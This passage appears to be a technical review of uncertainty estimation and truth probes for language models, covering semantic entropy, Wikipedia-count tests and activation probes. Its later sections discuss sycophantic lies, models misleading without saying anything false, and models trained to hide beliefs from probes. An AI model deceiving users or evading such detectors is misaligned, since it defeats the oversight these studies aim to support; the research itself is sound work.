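The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), is the aleatoric part, which no model can reduce. The epistemic part is KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ p\*(y) log(p\*(y) / p(y)), which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they diverge.

If only one answer y\* is right, p\* gives it probability 1. The aleatoric part is then zero, and the epistemic part reduces to −log p(y\*). The epistemic uncertainty is 0.11 for a model that gives the right answer probability 0.9, and 2.30 for a model that gives it 0.1.

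High entropy must then mean high epistemic uncertainty, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability when the distribution is spread out. For example, with three possible answers, an entropy of 1.0 or more means that no answer has a probability above 0.55. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least −log 0.55, or 0.60, whichever answer is right.

Low entropy gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It means that the model strongly favors one answer, but that answer may be wrong. Let δ be the cutoff for low entropy, γ the smallest probability that the favorite answer can have below that cutoff, and L the average of −log p(y\*) over all questions. Tomov and colleagues prove that

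Pr(epistemic uncertainty ≤ −log γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × Pr(H(p) ≤ δ))

Every confident mistake adds at least −log(1 − γ) to the model's total loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. For example, if a model had an average loss of 0.5 and gave its top answer a probability of at least 99% on four questions out of five, at least 86% of those confident answers would have to be right.

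The guarantee weakens on questions where models often make confident mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such a case for TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

A second model can catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least and found that disagreement with other models was still higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones less well when the model's own answers varied a lot.

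### Why the guarantee fails with several right answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers. One model gives each a probability of 0.5, and another gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows each model's epistemic uncertainty.

| Which answers are right | Model at 0.5/0.5 (entropy 0.69) | Model at 0.9/0.1 (entropy 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Only the second | 0.69 | 2.30 |
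| Both, equally | 0 | 0.51 |

If both answers are equally right, the evenly split model matches the true distribution exactly and has no epistemic uncertainty. The other model has lower entropy but higher epistemic uncertainty, so entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula can solve the problem using only the model's answer distribution. For any model distribution p over K answers, the true distribution might be identical to p, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the only right answer might instead be the one with the lowest probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. Any score computed only from p is the same in both cases.

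An ensemble of models can appear uncertain just because several answers are right. A common measure of an ensemble's uncertainty is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual models. Suppose three models each give a different answer with complete certainty. Their mutual information is the highest possible for three models, even if all three answers are equally right. In that case, the averaged distribution is perfect and its epistemic uncertainty is zero.

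Either high or low entropy can be a warning sign, depending on how many answers are right, and the user doesn't know that number. If a question were known to have ten equally good answers, low entropy would be the warning sign, because the model should have spread its probability over all ten.

### The test with Wikipedia counts

To see how much this matters for real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often Wikipedia states each right answer. They started from two existing datasets: MAQA, whose questions have several right answers, and AmbigQA, whose questions people can interpret in more than one way. A language model rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

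They then searched English Wikipedia, split into about 65 million short passages, for passages that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact in question. For the fire triangle they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the true distribution is nearly even. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They dropped questions if any right answer had no matching passage, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

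They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each question, they estimated the model's distribution from 30 samples and computed its epistemic uncertainty. The scores below give the chance that an estimator correctly picks which of two questions has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, is included for comparison.

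| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, all six models | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe, all six models | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network as probe, all six models | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information, two ensembles of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

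The ensembles' scores fell the most, from the highest of any method on TriviaQA to no better than guessing on MAQA. The probes' scores fell less, partly because they started lower. For the base version of Qwen, the linear probe scored 0.65 on both datasets. The proofs don't cover probes, which use a model's activations and not just its answer distribution, so the evidence against probes is only experimental.

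Tomov and colleagues describe the results as close to random. This description fits MAQA better than AmbigQA, where many questions have one dominant answer in the Wikipedia counts. In a variant of the test, they measured how well semantic entropy separated questions with high epistemic uncertainty from those with low. With the lowest of three thresholds, its AUROC for the base version of Gemma 3 12B was 0.95 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on MAQA and 0.78 on AmbigQA. Within the datasets, scores fell as the true answer distribution became more even, and on the most even questions many estimators did worse than guessing.

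Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the method does better on MAQA with a small model because such a model often knows none of the right answers, so its scattered answers reflect ignorance. Anyone who tested the method only on TriviaQA would conclude that it becomes more reliable as models grow.

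### Whether models should match text frequencies

These results depend on treating Wikipedia counts as the truth, which is doubtful when any right answer would satisfy the user. Under the method of Tomov and colleagues, a model that is always right can have higher epistemic uncertainty than one that is wrong half the time. A model that always answers "Elsa" to the question about *Frozen* scores about 0.89, because it gives Anna far less than the 33% that Wikipedia suggests. A model that is wrong half the time on a question with one right answer scores only 0.69.

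Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that models do better on facts that appear more often, and that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies. They repeated the counts with two other large text collections and got similar results, which shows that the counts are stable but not that a model should match them.

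Whether a model should vary its answers when several are right depends on its use. The 2026 paper *Position: Express Your Doubts* distinguishes between estimating a distribution and predicting a good response, and argues that different uses can require conflicting output probabilities. Tomov and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions gave the same answer every time to most questions, even those with several right answers. They consider this a defect, and it raises the measured epistemic uncertainty. But a user who asked for the name of one princess would not notice that the model always gives the same one.

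The impossibility proof holds for any true distribution, so it doesn't depend on Wikipedia. A similar argument applies to error rates. If a model divides its answers evenly between two options, its error rate is 0% if both are right, 50% if one is and 100% if neither is, and you can't tell from the even split which case applies. However, the proof shows only that entropy can be misleading. Measuring how often this happens on real questions requires experiments that count any right answer as correct.

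### Tests that accept any right answer

The matched triplets in *Why Don't You Know?* allow such a test. They also avoid a weakness of comparing TriviaQA with MAQA, which differ in topic and difficulty as well as in the number of right answers. The researchers had GPT-5 write three versions of each of 592 MAQA questions. People then checked the rewritten questions, correcting some and rejecting others, which left 539 triplets. GPT-5 also graded the models' replies against the list of right answers, and its grades matched a human grader's on at least 98% of a sample.

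The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for three small models trained to follow instructions. Semantic density, a related method, measures how much of a model's probability lies on answers close in meaning to its main answer.

| Model | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Semantic density, one right answer | Semantic density, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.741 | 0.528 |
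| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.589 | 0.401 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.490 |

Semantic entropy's performance fell only on Gemma, where it was still far better than random ranking. This result is much milder than the one from Wikipedia counts, though both used questions from the same dataset and models from the same families. It is also more relevant to a reviewer who wants to find wrong answers, because it measures whether the score predicts errors.

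The choice of method still matters. On Llama, semantic density ranked first of 20 estimators on questions with one right answer and twelfth on questions with several. This drop is expected, because semantic density counts every other right answer as evidence against the main one. Someone who chose it for its results on a trivia benchmark would have done better with semantic entropy on questions with several right answers.

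The researchers conclude that estimators generally weaken when several answers are right, citing lower rank correlations between uncertainty and correctness. But rank correlation also shrinks when fewer answers are wrong, and all three models made fewer errors on these questions. For the simplest estimator, the probability of the whole reply, the lower error rate accounts for most or all of the decline on Llama and Qwen, but only about a third of it on Gemma.

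The models' training may explain why semantic entropy still worked. If a model trained to follow instructions can produce several right answers but nearly always gives the same one, its right answers will look consistent. Semantic entropy might work less well on a base model that spread its answers more evenly, but the triplet tests did not include one.

Vague questions caused larger losses than questions with several right answers. The researchers mixed single-answer questions with vague versions of them, and counted a reply to a vague question as correct only if the model declined to answer or asked what the user meant. On this mix, the ratio for semantic entropy fell to 0.529 on Llama, 0.432 on Gemma and 0.391 on Qwen. The models hardly ever asked what the user meant; they picked one interpretation and answered as consistently as usual, so the score did little to flag these errors. Adding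 the questions with several right answers to the mix changed the ratios by less than 0.05.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, also accepted any right answer but found a bigger problem on AmbigQA. High semantic entropy went with a high error rate on questions that seemed unambiguous, but on questions that seemed ambiguous, the error rate was similar at low and high entropy. AmbigQA is a less clean test than the triplets because it mixes vaguely worded questions with ones that really do have several right answers. For example, the answer to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be 256 or 21, depending on whether one counts the levels after the difficulty stops increasing.

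Their remedy was to train a small network to predict errors from semantic entropy, then give it information about whether the question was ambiguous. These are the prediction-rejection ratios for Qwen3 14B:

| Information about ambiguity | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| The dataset's labels | 0.471 | 0.673 |
| Predictions from a second network | 0.513 | 0.759 |

The predicted labels helped more than the actual ones, which is odd, especially since the predictions were not very accurate (AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded prediction carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The second network's predictions may also contain information about errors unrelated to ambiguity. The gain from the actual labels, 0.03 to 0.05, is therefore a safer estimate of how much it helps to know that a question is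 ambiguous.

When a question is vaguely worded, one can also measure the ambiguity directly. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) has a model list possible clarifications of a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. "When did the series The Office end?" would produce groups for the British and American versions. The model never answers the question, so gaps in its knowledge of television can't distort the score. On average over three benchmarks, the method detected ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for the best method that compares answers. Both figures are low, but the method generated much less text. Nahum and colleagues also exclude clear questions with several right answers, such as the one about *Frozen*, because these have only one interpretation.

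### Dice, coins and stories

The true distribution for a game of chance is known exactly, so it doesn't have to be estimated from counts in text. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and recorded the token probabilities in the replies. Every reply was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from the theoretical ones. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, with entropy in bits as in the paper.

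| Prompt | Probability of the reply in theory | In GPT-4.1 | Entropy in theory | In GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 2.58 | 0.279 |
| Play rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.59 | 1.29 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.13 | 5.25 | 3.39 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten rolls of the die. Asking for a fair die lowered GPT-4.1's probability for its answer only from 0.96 to 0.92 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.30 to 0.59.

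Whether these replies count as correct depends on the standard. If any valid outcome is acceptable, the models made no mistakes and their low entropy was appropriate. If the user wants a random outcome, a model that always answers heads is useless, and this can't be seen from its low entropy. The second standard is clearly right for a coin flip, but less clearly right for another prompt, "Pick a Shakespeare play". Toney-Wails and Wails expect every play to be equally likely there too, though the prompt doesn't ask for that. Since no reply was invalid, the experiment can't show whether entropy predicts errors, but it does show that a model's answer probabilities can be a poor guide to the range of acceptable answers, even when that range is obvious.

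Stories have neither a right answer nor a theoretical distribution, so Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, used human variation as the standard. They took 500 writing prompts from an online forum, each with ten stories written by people. Four models then wrote ten stories per prompt under each of five sampling settings, producing 100,000 stories in all. The researchers measured how much the stories in each set of ten differed in meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure.

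Those three numbers define a point in three-dimensional space for each prompt. Garces Arias and colleagues drew the smallest convex region around the 500 human points, did the same for each model and setting, and measured how much the regions overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The highest overlap was 0.434, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Larger models did not clearly do better.

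This standard compares whole regions, so a model could match the human region while varying its stories on the wrong prompts. The human stories also come from different writers, and it isn't obvious that one model should vary as much as ten people. The more useful finding for uncertainty estimation is that sampling settings accounted for 39% to 72% of the variance in a model's diversity, depending on the model. Any score computed from the spread of sampled stories would therefore depend heavily on those settings, as well as on the prompt and the model. The score would also have no errors to predict, since no story is wrong.

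### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

If the answer distribution can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a method needs other information. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model during training and only the small model's activations after that. If a small model is unsure of the next token and a much larger one is confident, the missing information was probably available, and the small model's uncertainty is epistemic. If both are unsure, the text may allow several continuations. For example, a well-informed model will be sure of "Sweden" after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many continuations are natural after "Vänern is".

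They ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and larger ones with 30 and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They kept tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 and sorted them into two classes by whether the larger model's entropy was close to zero or also between 2 and 3. They trained a linear probe to predict a token's class from the small model's activations alone. To prevent shortcuts, they balanced the classes and made sure the same tokens came just before the classified token in both.

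The probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on other kinds of text:

| Small and larger model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament proceedings | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

On Wikipedia, the small LLaMA model's own entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54, because the researchers had selected tokens with similar entropy. The activations therefore contain information about the type of uncertainty that entropy does not. Transfer from encyclopedia articles to program code is also a bigger shift than most probes in this field have been tested on. The text was ordinary prose and code with no answer key.

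But the task was easier than real use. The two classes left out all tokens on which the larger model was moderately confident. When Ahdritz and colleagues included these, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Real text also doesn't contain equal numbers of the two classes. And the probe predicts the larger model's confidence, which can differ from the truth. If neither model has learned a fact, the method attributes the uncertainty to the text. When both have learned the same misconception, the small model may be confident, and the method then skips the token.

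Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need the larger model. They added one of the small model's own candidate tokens to a copy of the prompt, put that copy before the original prompt, and checked whether the model repeated the token. They expected it to do so if it lacked the relevant fact, and to keep its probability spread over several tokens if several were right. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B but 0.53 to 0.54 for the Pythia models, no better than entropy.

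The success of these probes seems to conflict with the weak probe results on MAQA, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. Ahdritz and colleagues predicted whether a larger model would be sure of a single token, and could draw examples from any text. Tomov and colleagues predicted the distance from Wikipedia frequencies for whole answers, with only 468 MAQA questions for training and testing together. To help settle which difference matters, researchers could train probes on a larger model's confidence in whole answers, then test whether they predict errors on questions with several right answers.

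Staliūnaitė and colleagues provide some evidence at the level of whole questions. On AmbigQA, where people labeled the ambiguous questions, classifiers using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, where the labels came from a language model, the classifiers did no better than semantic entropy, and both had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.56.

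## Probes trained on lists of true and false statements

The probes described so far learned from a model's graded answers or from a larger model's confidence. Other researchers train probes on a model's activations as it reads sentences that are plainly true or false. If these activations differ between true and false sentences in the same way on every subject, a probe could learn the difference from easily compiled lists of statements and then check whatever the model writes. A probe trained on one list of simple facts often works well on another. On negated sentences, other kinds of questions, and conversations, the results range from good to worse than guessing.

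### How to build a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built SAPLMA in three steps:

1. Collect statements with known labels. For five topics, including cities and chemical elements, they turned tables of facts into true sentences. They made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For a sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. This gave 6,084 statements, about half of them true.
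2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations of one layer at the end of the sentence, when the model has processed every word. In both models they used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from those numbers. SAPLMA's classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers.

Each probe was tested on a topic that was not in its training data. At the best of the five layers tested, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. For LLaMA-2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%.

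Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler probes and more uniform data. Each of their main lists follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." Their probes are linear, so each one amounts to a direction in the space of activations. Their "mass-mean" probe takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

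p(true) = σ(w · x)

Here μ is the average activation vector for each class, x is the vector for the statement being tested minus the overall average, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This held for LLaMA-2 13B and 70B with every training technique tested. The two lists differ in subject and sentence structure, so the result is good evidence that the activations contain something more general than a topic.

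The probes may instead detect probable text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish passages with a likely last word from passages with an unlikely one. These probes separated true from false statements well on lists where true statements are also probable, but did worse than chance on some lists where they are not. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country.

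"The Geometry of Truth" also tested whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds. It shifted the activations of false statements along that direction and measured how far the model moved toward labeling them true. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2 13B, a mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, compared with 0.33 for a direction found by logistic regression on the same data. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text classify truth poorly, but the mass-mean direction from that text still scored 0.70, so a direction can change the model's labels without being a reliable measure of truth.

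### Sentences the model wrote itself

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on text that the model had generated. They gave OPT-6.7B a true statement, had it write the next sentence, and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims. Three people checked these on the web and judged 48.6% to be true. The table compares results on the held-out topics with results on the generated sentences, where the probes could train on all six topics.

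| Layer (of 32) | Accuracy, held-out topics | Accuracy, generated sentences | AUROC, generated sentences | Accuracy, generated sentences, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 55.7% | 0.661 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 0.718 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 61.3% | 0.744 | 69.9% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 0.761 | 71.3% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 61.9% | 0.759 | 70.5% |

Much of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold. The probe classified about 70% of the generated sentences as true, though fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold and tested the probe on the rest. At layer 28, the new threshold averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5, and the probe's accuracy rose to 71.3%, higher than its accuracy on the held-out topics.

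The choice of layer did not carry over either. Layer 20 was the best on the lists but was worse than three of the other four layers at ranking the generated sentences, although differences of a few points could be due to chance with so few sentences. GPT-4 reached 84.4% on the same sentences when asked which were true, so at the time a stronger model was a better checker than the probe.

Some of the remaining errors may be grading mistakes. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Sentences from a table of facts are seldom mislabeled this way.

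### Negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three late layers they tried.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
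| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the first two columns were trained on other topics, with few or no negations. An accuracy of 37% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. For the last column, the training data included the original version of every test statement, plus negated statements from the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training lists but not in slightly different sentences.

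The failed repair is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because only about 3% of the training data was negated in the test on negated scientific facts (550 negated statements and about 16,000 original ones). A probe could fit such data well while getting most of the negations wrong. When Marks and Tegmark trained on city statements and their negations, accuracy improved on negated statements about Spanish words.

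Marks and Tegmark suggest that the misleading feature is "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, which makes "The city of Paris is in France" look true, but they are just as closely associated in the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) therefore separated two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

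The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using only unnegated sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes separated true and false sentences of this kind almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Validation on unnegated sentences alone would not have shown that the middle-layer probes generalized better.

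Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes failed in the last eight or so of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers, so layer choice can't fully explain the failure. They used an older model and trained a neural network instead of a linear probe, and either could have contributed.

### True statements and correct answers

A truth probe predicts whether a sentence is true, no matter who wrote it, while an uncertainty estimator has to predict whether the model's own answer is wrong. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct question answering from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under it.

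Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%. Before it answers, the chance of an error is 40%, but a truth probe has no sentence to classify. Once the model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the sentence is false and the answer is wrong, so detecting the false sentence also detects the error.

Swapping table rows to make training examples produces falsehoods that a model would rarely write, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen, whereas a model's own errors are falsehoods it assigned a high enough probability to generate, often because it never learned the fact. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models were very likely to understand. High accuracy on such lists shows that a probe can extract knowledge the model has. It is weaker evidence that the probe will catch errors caused by missing knowledge,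 because the activations may then contain nothing that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

Probes can nevertheless reveal more than the model's output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined cases where a probe and the model's output disagree about a statement, and noted that earlier work had found the probes more accurate on the whole. Truth probes can also answer multiple-choice questions. *LUMOS* (2026) attaches each of four options to the question, scores the results with SAPLMA and picks the highest-scoring option.

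### Other kinds of question

Researchers can remove the mismatch by training probes on whether the model's own answers were correct, as they do for the self-prediction probes discussed earlier. Orgad and colleagues did this for ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They read the activations at the tokens containing the answer, such as the name in a longer sentence, and obtained AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.95 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

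Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Many scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of correctness, because a baseline that used only the model's token probabilities, with no training, usually did about as well or better. The probes beat this baseline mostly when the two tasks required similar skills. They conclude that models have several encodings of truthfulness, each tied to a skill such as recalling facts.

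A test from August 2026 gave similar results with newer models. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) added a few trainable vectors to the model's input. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model, to make the activations easier for a linear probe to classify. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school math problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA). The first two columns of results show AUROCs for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The last two show AUROCs for probes trained on two datasets and tested on the third.

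| Test set | Linear probe, same dataset | PEP, same dataset | Linear probe, new dataset | PEP, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| MedQA | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.512 | 0.527 |

The same-dataset results are for Qwen3 8B and the others are for Gemma 3 12B, so the size of the drop partly reflects the change of model. But five of the six scores on new datasets are below 0.57, and Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that neither method transfers robustly. They suspect that the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error. The trivia answers are short, the math answers include worked steps, and the medical answers are multiple choice. The added vectors improved performance on questions from the training dataset but did not solve the transfer problem, and they made transfer worse on math.

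They also applied probes on one model to trivia answers written by another. The best detector was usually the largest model, Qwen3 32B, rather than the one that wrote the answer. This agrees with the earlier finding that Mistral could predict LLaMA-2's mistakes.

### Conversations and dishonest replies

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, extended the study of truth probes from single sentences to chats. They put 5,202 true and false statements, including negated ones, into prepared conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. They used Llama-3 8B and Ministral 8B, and always tested the probe on topics it had not been trained on.

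Probes trained on the bare statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly when a little small talk followed the statement. Training on short conversations instead of statements did not help, and Bürger and colleagues' classifier failed in a similar way. The probes use activations only from the end of the input, where information about an earlier falsehood may be weak.

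Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to look for truths and lies restored much of the accuracy. A phrase asking it to count letters helped less, so part of the gain came from giving every input the same ending. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that telling the model to judge correctness can improve transfer between factual tasks.

Even the good results on short conversations depend on a correction that is hard to make in practice. Before applying a probe, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which isn't available for a single new conversation. Their results therefore show that the probe's direction transfers, but not that a usable threshold does.

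*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts stayed stable. A probe that still classifies generic facts correctly partway through a conversation could therefore be wrong about the subject under discussion.

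Azaria and Mitchell foresaw a related problem with long replies, whose activations accumulate information from both correct and incorrect sentences. They suggested subtracting the activations recorded after the previous sentence. Other researchers have built probes specifically for long passages.

Probes also do poorly on replies that defer to the user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3 70B science and math questions, then asked again with a note from a supposedly expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on one kind of statement (factual, logical, fictional, ethical or definitional) had AUROCs above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four, but scored about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies.

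Detecting lies differs from detecting errors, because a model can be sincerely wrong. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that open models can also mislead without saying anything false, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag such replies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Activation probes could detect lies told on instruction, and did so better in more capable models, but they were much less accurate on these 13.

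### Is there a general truth direction?

Researchers have offered three explanations for these failures. The probes may have learned a surface feature of the statements. The model may encode truth differently for each kind of task. Or the model may have a general truth direction that probes trained on narrow data fail to isolate.

Negation provides the clearest evidence that probes can learn surface features instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method that needs no labels and trains a probe to give opposite scores to a sentence and its negation. On LLaMA 30B, the probe's accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, it gave plain sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They also list features that a probe might be tracking instead of truth, such as "true and easily verified online" or "commonly believed",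 and that no set of clearly labeled facts could fully rule out. Marks and Tegmark concede that their lists can't separate truth from common belief.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested more than 2,000 probes, including SAPLMA, on four families of models and found that true and false statements became harder to separate as they looked less like ordinary training text. This could happen because the probes rely on familiar wording, or because the model itself can recall a fact only when the wording is familiar. In the second case, training the probe better would not help.

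Besides poor transfer between datasets, the layer at which truth becomes readable also suggests separate encodings. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in early to middle layers for simple facts but much later for arithmetic. It also becomes readable late for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. The counting statements all used the same basic knowledge of where cities are, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the delay. Probes trained on simple facts performed much worse on statements that took several steps to check.

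Training on more varied data provides evidence for a general direction. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones improved Marks and Tegmark's probes on lists unrelated to numbers. Poulis and colleagues cite similar results from Liu et al. (2024), who found that probes trained on a single task failed on others but generalized better after training on more than 40 datasets. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of data together, it did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. They argue that the general direction was already there, alongside more specialized ones, and that narrow training had missed it.

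Success after joint training does not settle the matter, because separate encodings could produce it too. Suppose the activations consist of three numbers, and each kind of statement uses a different one to encode truth:

| Kind of statement | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +1 if true, −1 if false | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophantic replies | 0 | +1 if honest, −1 if not | 0 |
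| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | +1 if true, −1 if false |

Suppose a model represents truth with three unrelated numbers, one each for factual statements, sycophantic replies and arithmetic. A probe trained on factual statements uses only the first number, so it is useless on sycophantic replies. A probe trained on both kinds can add the first two numbers and classify both perfectly, but it will still be useless on arithmetic. If the model instead had one shared truth signal and some misleading features, more varied training data would cancel out the misleading features, and the probe should improve on arithmetic as well. The informative test is therefore whether adding some kinds of data improves results on a kind left out of training entirely. The results from Marks and Tegmark and from Liu et al. meet this standard, but the joint probe's success on sycophantic lies does not, because its training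 data included such lies.

It is also somewhat unclear what the joint probe measures. In one dataset, Ying and colleagues instruct the model to pretend to be dishonest, and count true statements as lies because they violate that instruction. A probe that correctly labels both this dataset and ordinary facts can't be tracking factual truth alone.

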